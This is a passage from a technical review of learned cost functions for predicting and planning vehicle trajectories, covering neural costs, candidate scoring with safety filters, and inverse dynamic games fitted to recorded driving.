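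| Single best trajectory | A fast, reliable optimiser is available, and one prediction per scene is enough | The scale of the weights is undetermined, and training is slow if each optimisation is slow |
| Langevin sampling | Differentiable features and dynamics, a cost too complex for a quadratic approximation, and a need for a range of predictions | Runs that are too short can predict well from a wrong cost |
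| Langevin sampling with a trajectory generator | The same conditions, with enough data to train a network and little time for each prediction | The generator may favour one manoeuvre and leave others unexplored |
| Fixed set from a motion planner | Few recordings, features with kinks or jumps, and distinct decisions such as yielding or passing | The weights depend on which candidates the planner supplies |

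## Combining hand-crafted features with neural networks

A linear cost can be too simple even when its features are well chosen. Each feature affects the cost in proportion to its value, so an extra metre of distance from an obstacle counts the same whether the obstacle is near or far. Features also cannot interact, so a given steering angle has the same cost at 10 m/s as at 30 m/s unless the researcher adds a feature that combines steering with speed. A neural network can learn these nonlinear effects and interactions from the recordings, but it makes the cost harder to interpret and may assign unreasonable costs to situations that the recordings do not cover.

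Each design in the table leaves more to the network than the one before it. Here φ_k(u) is the k-th feature of a whole trajectory, φₜ is the list of all features at time step t, and f, y and c are network outputs.

| Design | Cost of a trajectory | Network's input | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | Σ w_k φ_k(u) | A constant, or a description of the scene | The weights w_k |
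| Network on features, step by step | Σ f(φₜ) | The features at one time step | The cost of that step |
| Network on features, whole trajectory | f(φ₁, …, φ_T) | The features at all time steps | One cost |
| Candidate scoring | −Σ w_i y_i(u) | Several groups of features of one candidate | A score y_i for each group |
| Cost map | Σ c(cell at step t) | A grid of laser measurements | A cost for each grid cell |
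| Raw state | Σ c(xₜ, uₜ) | The state and controls at one step | The cost of that step |

### Learning the weights through a planner

The first design keeps the hand-crafted features and trains their weights together with a prediction network. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function*, built such a system, DIPP, to plan an automated car's path. Its network takes a map and the last two seconds of movement of the car and its ten nearest neighbours. It predicts where the neighbours will go and proposes an initial plan for the car. An optimiser then improves this plan over a five-second horizon by minimising

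½ Σ (ω_i c_i)²

Each c_i is a feature at one time step, such as the acceleration or the difference from the speed limit. Because ω_i is inside the square, the squared feature has a weight of ω_i²/2.

Training compares the finished plan with the recorded trajectory and backpropagates the error through the optimiser's iterations to the weights. In the one-second example, weights of 1 and 2 give a best acceleration of 5/(1 + 2), or 1.67 m/s². If the driver chose 1 m/s², the plan is 0.67 m/s² too high. Raising w₂ lowers the planned acceleration at a rate of 5/9, so the squared error has a derivative of 2 × 0.67 × (−0.56) ≈ −0.74 with respect to w₂. Gradient descent therefore raises w₂, and an increase of 0.74 brings the planned acceleration down to 1.34 m/s².

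In DIPP, a small network outputs the weights, but its input is a fixed dummy value, so the weights are the same in every scene and as easy to list as those of any linear cost. All seven learned weights are within a factor of two of the hand-tuned ones. With the learned weights, the planning error, averaged over one, three and five seconds, fell from 1.83 m to 1.58 m, and collisions and departures from the route in 100 replayed scenes fell from 13 to 5. However, the hand-tuned weights may have been a weak baseline, because in another of the team's comparisons, a planner with a pre-specified cost and a separately trained predictor had an error of 1.65 m and failed in 7 scenes.

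Much of the accuracy comes from the initial plan. When the optimiser started from zero acceleration and steering, the error rose to 2.67 m. A network trained to imitate the recordings without any planner had an average error of only 1.31 m, so minimising the learned cost seems to move a good initial guess away from what the driver did. But the planner drove far better when each method controlled the car in the replayed scenes. The imitation network crashed or left the route in all 100 scenes.

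The optimiser also ran for only two iterations during training but for up to 50 in testing. On a quadratic cost, two iterations with DIPP's training step size of 0.4 cover 64% of the distance to the minimum. If a plan starts at zero and has to reach 1 m/s² after two iterations, training will put the minimum at 1.56 m/s², and the longer test run will end there. Unfinished Langevin sampling causes the same distortion. The effect was probably small in DIPP because the initial plans were good, and training with three iterations lowered the error only to 1.55 m.

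Huang, Liu and colleagues warn that the weights also balance the features' different scales and may not reflect what matters to human drivers. DIPP was also trained on the trajectories of Waymo's recording cars, and Zhang and colleagues analyse those cars' behaviour as that of automated vehicles. The learned weights may therefore partly reflect how Waymo's software drives.

For safety, the team fixed ω at 10 for collisions and red lights, so training could not reduce these penalties. The penalties discourage violations but do not rule them out. Coming 0.1 m too close to another car at one checked moment adds a penalty of ½(10 × 0.1)² = 0.5, about the same as driving 5 m/s below the speed limit for 1.3 seconds. This is reasonable as long as the required distance includes a safety margin. *A Gauss-Newton-Induced Structure-Exploiting Algorithm for Differentiable Optimal Control* (2025) instead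 combines personalised driver weights with hard limits on the states and controls, which no choice of weights can override.

### Weights that change with the scene

If the network receives a description of the scene instead of a constant, it can produce different weights for a motorway and a car park. In *ZipMPC* (2025), a network takes the curvature of the road ahead and a few other variables, and outputs cost parameters for a controller. Some of these parameters stay the same over the planning horizon and others vary from step to step. The network learns from a controller with a longer horizon rather than from human drivers, so the paper demonstrates the architecture without measuring human preferences.

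Weights that vary with the scene can easily fit noise instead of the driver's preferences. A network could fit the accelerations of 1 and 1.4 m/s² from the one-second example exactly by giving w₂/w₁ a different value on each day, based on an irrelevant difference between the scenes, such as a parked car. The weights would still be readable, but they would no longer describe one driver. Training such a network therefore requires recordings of many drivers in many similar scenes.

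*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (June 2026) also trains the predictions, the initial plan and the cost weights through a planner, but its predictor is a diffusion model, which generates trajectories by gradually removing noise. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (June 2026), a language model sets each cost weight to a whole number from 0 to 10 based on a description of the scene and a user's request, and explains the change in plain words. This makes the weights easy to understand, but the method is not inverse optimal control because the weights come from instructions and the model's general knowledge rather than from recorded driving.

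### From Gaussian processes to networks on features

Before neural networks became the usual choice, researchers used Gaussian processes to make the cost a nonlinear function of the features. In the version that Levine and Koltun used in 2012, the reward for a list of features φ is

r(φ) = Σ α_j k(φ, φʲ), with k(φ, φʲ) = β exp(−½ Σ λ_k (φ_k − φʲ_k)²)

plus, if the researcher wishes, an ordinary linear part. Each φʲ is the list of features at one point on a recorded trajectory, and α_j sets how much that point affects the reward nearby. The numbers λ_k retain some readability, because a λ_k of zero means that the reward ignores feature k. The method favours small values of λ_k unless the data support larger ones.

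Levine and Koltun compared linear rewards with nonlinear rewards modeled by a Gaussian process on simulated tasks. When the only features for a two-link robot arm were the coordinates of its tip, only the Gaussian process learned the true reward, because the linear version could not represent it. When the features suited a linear reward, the linear version needed fewer examples. The main practical limit of a Gaussian process is the number of points it can handle. The standard calculation inverts a matrix with one row per point, and the work grows with the cube of the number of points. This is easy with a few hundred points but impractical with millions.

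Xu and colleagues feed their ten driving features into neural networks. Their smaller network is a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which passes the ten features of one time step through two hidden layers of 64 units and outputs a cost. It has about 4,900 parameters, compared with ten weights in the linear cost. A single hidden unit can change how distance affects the cost. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 10 − d), where d is the distance to an obstacle in metres, outputs 5 at 5 m, 4 at 6 m and 0 at both 50 m and 51 m. Other units can respond to combinations such as large steering at high speed.

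The larger network is a *convolutional neural network* (CNN) with about 174,000 parameters. Its input is the features of all 40 time steps. The first layer covers windows of 0.4 seconds, and later layers combine these into windows of about 1 second, 2.2 seconds and finally the whole trajectory.

The MLP's cost is *Markovian*, meaning it is a sum of costs that each depend on only one time step. The CNN's cost is not, so it can account for timing. Suppose a driver brakes briefly twice, returning to the original speed each time. The driver seems hesitant if the two slowdowns are half a second apart, but may be responding to separate events if they are two seconds apart. A Markovian cost is nearly the same in both cases because the speeds and accelerations are nearly the same, whereas the CNN can assign a higher cost to the hesitant version.

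This freedom limits the choice of optimiser. Fast solvers such as iLQR work through a trajectory step by step and assume that each step has its own cost. The CNN violates this assumption because the best way to finish a trajectory depends on how it began. Langevin sampling avoids this problem because it needs only the gradient of the total cost. The Laplace approximation suits neither network well because both are piecewise linear and add no curvature of their own. The Hessian therefore contains only the curvature of the features, multiplied by slopes that may be positive or negative.

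The table gives the RMSE of the predictions on the Massachusetts highway data, in metres.

| Time ahead | Linear cost | MLP cost | CNN cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.255 | 0.237 | 0.234 |
| 2 s | 0.401 | 0.379 | 0.372 |
| 3 s | 0.637 | 0.607 | 0.572 |

At three seconds, the MLP reduces the linear cost's error by about 5% (3 cm) and the CNN by about 10% (6.5 cm). The CNN barely improves on the MLP at one and two seconds, which suggests that timing matters mostly over longer horizons. Switching from iLQR to Langevin sampling matters more, reducing the linear cost's three-second error from 0.786 m to 0.637 m.

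This comparison uses a single highway data set of repeated trips along one stretch of road. Xu and colleagues split it at random, so the networks were trained and tested on the same road. The team reports one figure for each cost function, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs. Training also took longer, at about ten minutes per pass through the data instead of three, or nearly seven hours in total instead of two.

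Neither network has a single weight for each feature. The closest equivalent is the derivative of the cost with respect to the feature, which varies between situations. For the hidden unit above, the derivative with respect to distance is −1 below 10 m and 0 beyond. A researcher can plot such derivatives over many recordings and check that their signs are sensible, but a table of ten weights no longer describes the cost. The architecture also doesn't guarantee that a collision has a high cost.

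A more restricted network can make the optimisation easier. *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic* (2026) embeds input convex neural networks in a lane-change planner. The output of such a network is always a convex function of its inputs, so the network itself cannot create false minima that trap a solver. In the planner, learned functions replace two terms that are too slow to compute exactly in real time: the safety cost in the surrounding traffic, and the lowest possible sideways discomfort for a lane change of a given duration. However, convexity rules out some realistic preferences. A driver may be equally happy to pass before or after another car, but a convex function cannot assign a higher cost to the collision between these two options than to the options themselves.

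### Scoring candidates behind a safety filter

A network can also score a fixed set of candidate trajectories, which removes the need for an optimiser. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) tested this design in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. Their system, DriveIRL, from the self-driving car company Motional, generates 50 to 150 trajectories that follow the planned route, with accelerations from −5 to 1.5 m/s². A hand-written safety filter discards the dangerous ones, and a network with about 88,700 parameters scores the rest.

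The network receives six groups of features, including the time to collision, the gap and relative speed to the vehicle ahead, and the maximum jerk. It turns each group into a score y_i between −1 and 1, and the total reward is the weighted sum of these scores. The limits on the scores prevent a strange trajectory from getting an arbitrarily high reward. The October 2026 design in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) similarly keeps its costs between 0 and 100. The weights are harder to interpret than those of a linear cost, because each y_i also depends on the other groups. In 1,000 simulated scenarios, collisions rose from 1 to 18 when the team replaced the network with one that kept the groups separate, so interactions between the groups probably matter.

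Training uses the maximum-entropy formula with two changes. First, the target is the candidate closest to the recorded trajectory rather than the recording itself. Using the recording lowered the comfort score from 0.84 to 0.55, since none of the candidates moves quite like a human driver. The second change multiplies each example's loss by (1 − P)², where P is the probability that the model gives to the target. The multiplier is 25 times as large at P = 0.5 as at P = 0.9. This gives difficult scenes more weight, but as a result the fitted probabilities no longer measure how much drivers vary.

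The safety filter assumes that the vehicles ahead brake at 3.5 m/s². It checks whether the car could follow a candidate trajectory for one second, then brake at 2.5 m/s², and still stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle in front. Training cannot weaken this rule. In 3,000 simulated test scenarios, the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.3% to 0.1%. Hu and colleagues describe a similar split across the field, where learned components mostly make higher-level decisions and conventional methods below them serve as a safety layer.

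On the Strip, DriveIRL drove 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter, and the safety driver intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where this was mandatory. The test shows that a planner with a learned reward can control a real car in dense traffic, but fewer than 20 miles is too short a distance to establish how safe it is.

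Phan-Minh and colleagues trained the network on three-fifths of a data set with about 556 hours of skilled human driving. They had removed lane changes from the data because they mainly wanted the network to learn how to follow other vehicles. The baselines were a standard car-following model and a car that holds its speed. They did not report results for a linear cost with the same features and candidate trajectories, so we cannot tell how much the network contributed.

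### Putting the network in the dynamics

A network can also change the predicted motion instead of the cost. Grigorescu and Zaha (2025), in *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles*, add a learned term h to the bicycle model f:

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, uₜ) + h(sₜ)

Here z is the vehicle's position and heading, and s contains its recent states and a series of grids, built from laser and radar data, that mark free areas. The term h is meant to capture how the surroundings will affect the vehicle's motion. Grigorescu and Zaha first use the maximum-entropy method to fit the linear weights of a simple reward based on the distance from a reference route. They then use this reward to train the network by reinforcement learning. A controller with explicit constraints chooses the speed and steering. They tested the system in a simulator, on a mobile robot and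 on a full-sized car on public roads.

The reward weights stay simple, but they no longer explain all of the behaviour. A high cost for approaching a crossing quickly could explain why a driver slows down before it, but so could a learned term that slows the predicted car there. It may not be possible to tell which is right from the recordings alone. The learned term can also undo a main advantage of inverse optimal control, which is that every prediction obeys the laws of vehicle motion. In the printed equations, the same speed correction is added to both position coordinates whatever the car's heading, so it can move the predicted car sideways.

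### Pretraining on a manual cost

Networks that take sensor data must learn their own features, and recorded trajectories provide little information about costs away from the paths people drove. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, addressed this by first training the network to copy a hand-written cost function. The network maps a grid of laser measurements around the vehicle to a cost for each cell.

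In the maximum-entropy stage, the training signal for a cell is the difference between how often the recorded drivers crossed it and how often the model's paths do. If the recorded path crosses a cell once and the model's paths cross it 20% of the time, the difference is 0.8, and training lowers the cell's cost. If neither set of paths crosses a cell, the difference is zero, so a flight of stairs far from every path provides no signal. But the manual cost provides a target for every cell of every scan, without human labelling.

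The data were 25,000 recordings of 13 drivers in the centre of Milton Keynes, an English city. Lower is better for both measures in the table. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded paths, and the second is the modified Hausdorff distance, which measures how far the model's paths are from the recorded ones.

| Cost | Negative log-likelihood | Modified Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
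| Manual | 56.4 | 0.286 |
| Learned without pretraining | 47.5 | 0.218 |
| Learned with pretraining | 46.8 | 0.182 |

Learning from the drivers accounts for most of the gain in likelihood. Pretraining lowers the negative log-likelihood by less than a further 2% but reduces the distance by about a sixth. The manual cost used the range of heights within a cell, so in rare cases it treated some slopes as obstacles and some stairs as passable. The refined network classified both correctly in the examples that Wulfmeier and colleagues show.

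Anyone can view the refined cost as a map and compare it with the manual cost, but it cannot be read as a list of weights. Pretraining on the manual cost does not act as a safety constraint, because later training can overwrite what the network learned. Wulfmeier and colleagues limited this by stopping the refinement early, and suggested learning only the difference between the manual cost and the drivers' cost. If the network's output were bounded, the learned difference could not cancel a manual penalty larger than the bound. The networks and data sets of 2016 were small by current standards, but larger networks also get too little training signal away from recorded paths.

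### Learning from raw states

*Guided Cost Learning*, also from 2016, relies most on the network, which receives the state and controls directly instead of hand-crafted features. Its tests used robots rather than cars, including a real PR2 robot that learned to place a dish gently in a rack. The method does not need known dynamics because it fits linear models to the robot's attempts. This was a major advance for robots that handle objects, but it matters less for cars, whose dynamics are well understood.

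Without hand-crafted features, many more cost functions fit the same recordings. *Guided Cost Learning* adds two penalties that favour simpler costs, but one of them is designed for tasks with a clear end, such as placing the dish, and driving along a road has no such end. Training can also fail in a way that is less likely with a few fixed features. The network can lower the cost in a narrow region around each recording, and if the generated samples never enter that region, the estimate of Z does not change and the apparent fit improves without limit. *Guided Cost Learning* reports that this happened often in small batches, and therefore adds the recordings to the samples.

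For difficult tasks, the team suggests keeping the policy that training produces alongside the cost, even if the cost is not good enough to use elsewhere. This helps someone who needs a working robot, but not someone who wants to learn a driver's preferences. A driving version would also need map or sensor data as input, because position, heading and speed do not reveal where the lane is. It would have no built-in safety rules and no weights that a person could interpret. Wu and colleagues' version of the method did poorly on new roads in their driving tests.

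### Checking a neural cost

The most useful baseline is a linear cost with the same features, training data, test data and optimiser, tuned as carefully as the network. Xu and colleagues compare their CNN with a linear cost in this way, and without that comparison the CNN's error of 0.572 m would be hard to interpret. Because the gains are only a few centimetres, each model should be trained several times from different random starting values. If the linear model's errors vary by 3 cm between runs, a 3 cm improvement could be due to chance.

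A network can have a small average error on recorded trajectories and still assign low costs to states where nobody drives. Suppose all the recorded gaps between cars are longer than 10 m, and the network has learned from a few noisy examples that the cost falls by 0.05 per metre as the gap shrinks from 12 m to 10 m. A network made of piecewise linear units will often continue this slope to shorter gaps, so a collision would cost 0.5 less than a 10 m gap. Training corrects this error only if the sampler visits those shorter gaps. With a Gaussian process without a linear part, the reward instead returns to zero far from the recorded states. This is harmless if the recorded states have positive rewards, but if their rewards are negative, unknown states get a higher reward than recorded ones.

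One way to find such regions is to compute the cost of obviously bad trajectories, such as driving into a parked car or leaving the road. Wulfmeier and colleagues did something similar when they tested whether their cost maps could be used to distinguish real trajectories from artificial collisions. They also found the opposite error, where the learned maps showed additional obstacles starting about 13 m from the vehicle, which was simply the length of the recorded trajectories.

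The optimiser should also start from several trajectories, such as constant speed, hard braking and a lane change to either side, because the starting point can affect the prediction. In DIPP, starting from zero controls instead of the network's initial plan increased the error by 69%. If every start leads to the same result, the cost function probably determines the prediction. If the results differ, the researcher should compare their costs. When another start leads to a trajectory that has a lower cost but is further from the driver's actual one, the original prediction was accurate because of its starting point, and a better optimiser would make it worse.

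## Predicting drivers who react to one another

To minimise a cost that includes the distance to other vehicles, a model needs those vehicles' future positions. Most work on single drivers takes these positions as given. In most of their tests, Xu and colleagues assume that the positions are known and would stay the same whatever the modelled driver did. They acknowledge that a real system would have to predict them, but do not address that problem.

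### Why fixed futures fail in a merge

Suppose car A is on a freeway and car B is on the entry ramp, and they will reach the merge point at the same moment if both hold their speed. Let a and b be the distances in metres by which A and B get ahead of that schedule, with negative numbers for falling behind. Each driver dislikes departing from the schedule and dislikes a gap shorter than 12 m:

C_A = a² + (12 − |a − b|)²

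C_B = b² + (12 − |a − b|)²

The gap penalty applies only when the gap is below 12 m. If A assumes that B will keep to the schedule, A's cost is lowest at both a = 6 and a = −6. B faces the same choice. If both decide to go first, then a = b = 6 and they collide. If A goes first and B drops back, the gap is 12 m, but both have moved further than they needed to. Had A known that B would drop back by 6 m, A would have moved ahead by only 3 m. In both cases, each driver wrongly assumed that the other would keep to the schedule.

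An automated car that plans this way may wait at the end of the ramp for a gap that the other driver would have opened. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* that a planner cannot predict other drivers first and then choose its own path, because changing the path may change the prediction.

Tests that use the other cars' recorded futures hide this problem, because a recording of B braking already contains the outcome of the negotiation.

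### Adding up everyone's costs

The simplest remedy is to choose all the drivers' controls together to minimize the sum of their costs. In the merge, this gives a = 4.8 and b = −4.8 if A goes first, with a gap of 9.6 m. The maximum-entropy model still applies, with the probability of a joint set of trajectories now proportional to exp(−(C_A + C_B)).

Xu and colleagues used this approach to control up to 64 vehicles at once in the NGSIM recordings, optimizing 80 controls per vehicle, or up to 5,120 values together. The RMSE four seconds ahead was 2.262 m, compared with 4.962 m for PS-GAIL, an imitation-learning method in which all vehicles share one learned driving policy. This shows that a learned cost can produce plausible traffic without the neighbours' future trajectories as input. But PS-GAIL differs from the method in much more than how it couples the vehicles, so the comparison does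 not show how much the summed cost contributed.

Summing the costs implies that drivers care about strangers' comfort as much as their own. A driver in such a model would brake hard if this reduced two other drivers' combined braking by slightly more than the braking it added to their own. The courtesy feature described earlier is less extreme because its weight is learned from the data and can be small.

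### Deciding whether to yield or pass

In the merge, the main uncertainty is who goes first. A driver who goes in front and one who drops back follow quite different trajectories, and the average of the two would be a collision. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore model the decision separately from the trajectory:

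p(trajectory) = Σ P(decision) × p(trajectory | decision)

The sum runs over the possible decisions. The car on the ramp can merge in front or behind, and the car on the freeway can yield or pass. Each of the four decisions has its own linear cost, because a driver who drops back may care more about comfort and less about speed than one who goes in front. The goal is a point ahead of or behind the other car, depending on the decision. Only the cost for merging in front includes a courtesy feature.

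The team fits these four costs with the Laplace approximation. That method ignores distant alternatives, which is harmless here because a separate maximum-entropy model predicts the choice between them. This model uses two features of each decision: the cost of its best trajectory and the angle through which the line between the two cars turns. If merging in front costs 2 units more than merging behind, the weight on cost is 0.5, and the angles make no difference, then the probability of merging in front is 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

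All these probabilities depend on the other car's future path, so an automated car can consider several plans and predict how the human driver would respond to each. The model assumes that the human responds to a plan as if they knew it, and that the plan does not change in response to the human.

The data were 134 merges on the I-80 freeway from NGSIM, 80 for training and 54 for testing. To test the predicted decisions, the team cut the test merges into 2,000 one-second pieces and compared four possible manoeuvres for each, including the real one. The table gives squared errors in the predicted probabilities (lower is better), with extra weight on some errors in the second and third rows.

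| Error | Hidden Markov model | Neural network | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little probability for the true manoeuvre | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| False alarms about aggressive manoeuvres | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Errors on dangerous manoeuvres | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.070 |
| Total | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.205 |

The hierarchical model has the best total score but is the worst of the three at recognising what the driver did, so its lead depends on how the score weights the different errors. In 20 test merges, the predicted trajectories were on average 0.62 m from the recorded path over three seconds, with a range of 0.36 m to 1.01 m. The model received the other car's future path in these tests, and the team reports no comparison with another method.

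### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A game lets the influence run both ways without assuming that drivers share a goal. Let U_i be driver i's plan and J_i the driver's cost, which also depends on everyone else's plans, U_−i. Driver i's *best response* is the plan with the lowest J_i given U_−i. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of plans U* in which every plan is a best response to the others. For every driver i and every alternative plan U_i,

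J_i(U_i*, U_−i*) ≤ J_i(U_i, U_−i*)

No driver can then do better by changing only their own plan. In the merge with A in front, A's best response is a = (12 + b)/2 and B's is b = (a − 12)/2. Both equations hold only at a = 4 and b = −4.

| Assumption | a (m) | b (m) | Gap (m) | Cost to each driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes the other's future as fixed | 6 | −6 | 12 | 36 |
| Both minimise the summed cost | 4.8 | −4.8 | 9.6 | 28.8 |
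| Nash equilibrium | 4 | −4 | 8 | 32 |

Minimising the sum of the costs leaves both drivers better off than the equilibrium does, but selfish drivers would not keep to it. If B drops back by 4.8 m, A can reduce its cost from 28.8 to 25.9 by moving ahead only 3.6 m. The gap is narrower at equilibrium because neither driver counts the benefit of a wider gap to the other.

The equilibrium in this example also minimises a single function, a² + b² + (12 − a + b)², which counts the shared gap penalty once, whereas the sum of the two drivers' costs counts it twice. Games with such a function are called potential games, and an ordinary optimiser can solve them. Most driving games are not potential games, because drivers weigh the same gap differently.

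Games also differ in what each driver chooses. In an *open-loop* game, each driver commits to a whole sequence of controls at the start. In a *feedback* game, each driver chooses a rule that sets the controls at each moment based on where all the cars are, taking into account that the other drivers will adjust too. Feedback games are closer to real driving but harder to solve.

### Fitting an inverse game

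An inverse game infers the drivers' costs from recorded trajectories, assuming that the trajectories form an equilibrium apart from noise. Fitting is bilevel, as in the racing study described earlier, but the inner problem is now a game. If the measurement errors are Gaussian, the outer problem is a least-squares fit to the recordings.

Solving the outer problem requires knowing how the equilibrium changes with the weights. Suppose both drivers in the merge have the same unknown weight w on the gap penalty. A's best-response condition is a = w(12 − a + b), and by symmetry b = −a, so a = 12w/(1 + 2w). At w = 1, A moves ahead by 4 m, and this distance increases at a rate of 4/3 m per unit of w. Real games have no such formula, but the derivative can still be computed. Jain and colleagues differentiate the equilibrium conditions of all drivers at the solution and solve the resulting system of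 linear equations, so they do not need to trace the derivative through every iteration of the solver.

The fitted weights depend on the kind of coupling the researcher assumes. If A and B really minimise the summed cost with a weight of 1, the recording shows a = 4.8 and b = −4.8. A researcher who fits a Nash game to this recording finds w = 2 instead of 1, because each driver's concern for the other looks like a stronger dislike of short gaps.

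This example also helps defend the single-driver methods. In an open-loop equilibrium, each driver's plan is a best response to what the others did, so a researcher who fits A's cost while holding B's recorded path fixed recovers the correct weight. Holding the other driver's path fixed can therefore be acceptable for learning a cost, even though it fails when using that cost to predict a new merge.

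Early methods for inverse games minimised the slope of each driver's cost at the recorded trajectory, which requires complete recordings of states and controls. Later methods impose the equilibrium conditions as constraints and can work with noisy, partial observations.

### Neural networks inside the game

*Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2025) uses neural networks for two parts of the inverse game. One network generates trajectories that each agent might follow if it were alone, and another computes the interaction cost of any pair of trajectories. The solution is a *mixed-strategy* equilibrium, where each agent has a probability distribution over trajectories instead of a single plan. Each agent trades off the expected interaction cost against staying close to its solo distribution. The equilibrium probability of a trajectory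 is therefore proportional to its solo probability times exp(−expected interaction cost).

For example, suppose A would go with probability 0.6 if alone and B with probability 0.5, and the interaction cost is 2 if both go and zero otherwise. At equilibrium, these probabilities fall to about 0.46 and 0.29, and the chance that both go falls from 30% to 13%. Some chance remains because the two agents choose independently. Separate distributions cannot represent that exactly one of them will go, although frequent replanning reduces the problem.

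The networks trained in 18 minutes on 50 simulated trials in which five agents cross a circle to the opposite side. A robot using the learned game collided in 1% of tests, compared with 8% when it used only the solo trajectories and none when it had full knowledge of the other agents' cost functions.

Jain and colleagues address uncertainty about the other driver's goal with a network that takes the last 15 time steps as input and outputs a distribution over the goal. During training, a game solver computes trajectories from samples of this distribution, and the network is trained to make them match the observed trajectories, so nobody has to label the true goals. After training, the network infers goals without the solver, so drawing 1,000 samples takes about 7 milliseconds.

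They tested this in 1,500 simulated encounters at an intersection, where the other car either goes straight or turns left across the robot's path. The hardest cases are those where the other car turns left and arrives first. Counting any approach closer than the closest one in runs with the true goal as a collision, the rates were:

| Method | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Planning for the whole distribution of goals | 0.0% |
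| Planning for the most probable goal | 0.78% |
| Maximum-likelihood estimate of the goal | 17.05% |
| Random goal from the learned prior, ignoring the observed behaviour | 17.83% |

Using the maximum-likelihood estimate was hardly better than ignoring the other car's behaviour. Before that car enters the intersection, many goals explain its motion equally well, so the estimate is almost arbitrary, but the planner treats it as certain. In a separate highway simulation, the method's estimate of a driver's desired speed correctly remained uncertain while a slower car blocked the way.

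*A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to set each vehicle's cost weights. The network takes recent trajectories and, where available, a map, and outputs four positive weights per vehicle, for distance from the goal, closeness to other vehicles, leaving the lane and control effort. Training uses the maximum-entropy formula with 30 generated trajectories for each of 500 demonstrations. A feedback game then computes the motion, penalizing departures from a reference policy up to ten times more strongly when vehicles are close together.

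In simulated ramp merges with five vehicles, the full method had no collisions, compared with one when the penalty's strength was fixed and six for a planner that assumed constant speeds. It is less clear how well the network recovers the true weights, because the paper defines the recovery error as one minus the average cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1 when all weights are positive, but reports values as high as 6.51.

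None of these three studies tested its method on recorded human driving, which Liu and colleagues list among their limitations. The simulated agents play games, which favours methods that assume a game. However, Jain and colleagues cite two 2023 forecasting systems, by Diehl's and Lidard's teams, in which adding a game to a neural network improved predictions on human data.

### A game fitted to drivers in Washington

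The October 2026 study by Khakpour and colleagues tests directly whether a game predicts human drivers better than other ways of coupling them. It covers the four intersections in the Foggy Bottom recordings. The team fits ten parameters for each vehicle:

- the desired speed, and weights on keeping to it, on acceleration and on sideways acceleration;
- weights on the final position, speed and heading;
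- weights on the gap to the car ahead and on predicted conflicts, and a perception delay of up to three seconds.

The gap term uses the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following distance. For a driver moving at 8 m/s behind a car of equal speed, the desired gap is 2 m plus the distance covered in 1.9 seconds, or about 17 m. Only gaps shorter than the desired one add to the cost.

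The conflict term applies to vehicles in other streams of traffic. It extrapolates both cars' positions at constant velocity, applies the bell-shaped penalty described earlier to the distance between them after 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds, and sums the three values. For two cars travelling at 8 m/s, each 10 m from a right-angled crossing, the sum is about 1.3. If one of them is 20 m away instead, the sum is 0.02. A separate barrier penalises contact. The delay matters because the conflict and gap terms use the other car's position from when the driver last perceived it.

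The solver finds an equilibrium by extending iLQR from one driver to several. In each round, it solves the simplified feedback game for all the vehicles at once and moves their plans part of the way towards the solution.

Fitting uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the error to decide which parameters to try next. It adjusts one vehicle's parameters at a time, trying 28 sets in each of two rounds and solving the whole game, with up to six vehicles, for each set. The average position error was 1.00 m for the 819 vehicles used in fitting, compared with 1.03 m and 1.05 m for versions of the model without a game. The low error is not strong evidence for the game, since ten free parameters can fit a short trajectory under many assumptions.

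Prediction is a harder test. Each of the 96 held-out vehicles received the average parameters for its group, defined by its manoeuvre and whether the intersection has signals. The models knew each vehicle's starting state and route but not where it would end up. The team compared five:

- **Game:** each driver minimises their own cost and anticipates the others.
- **Independent:** each driver minimises the same kind of cost against fixed predictions of the others.
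- **Cooperative:** all drivers minimise the sum of their costs.
- **Maximum-entropy IRL:** Wu and colleagues' method, with one set of weights for all drivers and constant-speed predictions of the others.
- **SUMO:** a widely used traffic simulator with hand-written rules, whose nine parameters the team fitted in the same way as the game's.

The first three share the same cost terms and solver but were fitted separately. The table gives average position errors in metres. A partner is another interacting vehicle within 20 m.

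| Model | Held-out vehicles (96) | With a partner (58) | Without (38) | Cross-validation (819) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 7.42 | 8.11 | 6.37 | 7.45 |
| Independent | 7.79 | 8.68 | 6.42 | 7.78 |
| Cooperative | 7.91 | 8.87 | 6.44 | 7.77 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 8.03 | 8.36 | 7.53 | 8.38 |
| SUMO | 11.69 | 12.96 | 9.76 | 11.06 |

The team divided the 370 training cases into ten parts for cross-validation and predicted each part with parameters from the other nine. The game's position error was lower than the independent version's by 0.33 m, the cooperative version's by 0.32 m, IRL's by 0.93 m and SUMO's by 3.61 m (p < 0.001 for each). When the models were also given the end point, none of the differences in position error was significant.

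The game's lead over the other two versions of the model comes mainly from vehicles that had a partner to interact with. In cross-validation, the game beat the independent version by 0.47 m for vehicles with a partner and by 0.07 m for those without. It beat the cooperative version by 0.42 m and 0.15 m, respectively. One would expect this if drivers anticipate each other but look after their own interests.

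The lead over IRL was nearly the same with a partner (0.93 m) as without one (0.94 m), so it probably comes from the cost terms and the parameters for each group, not from the game.

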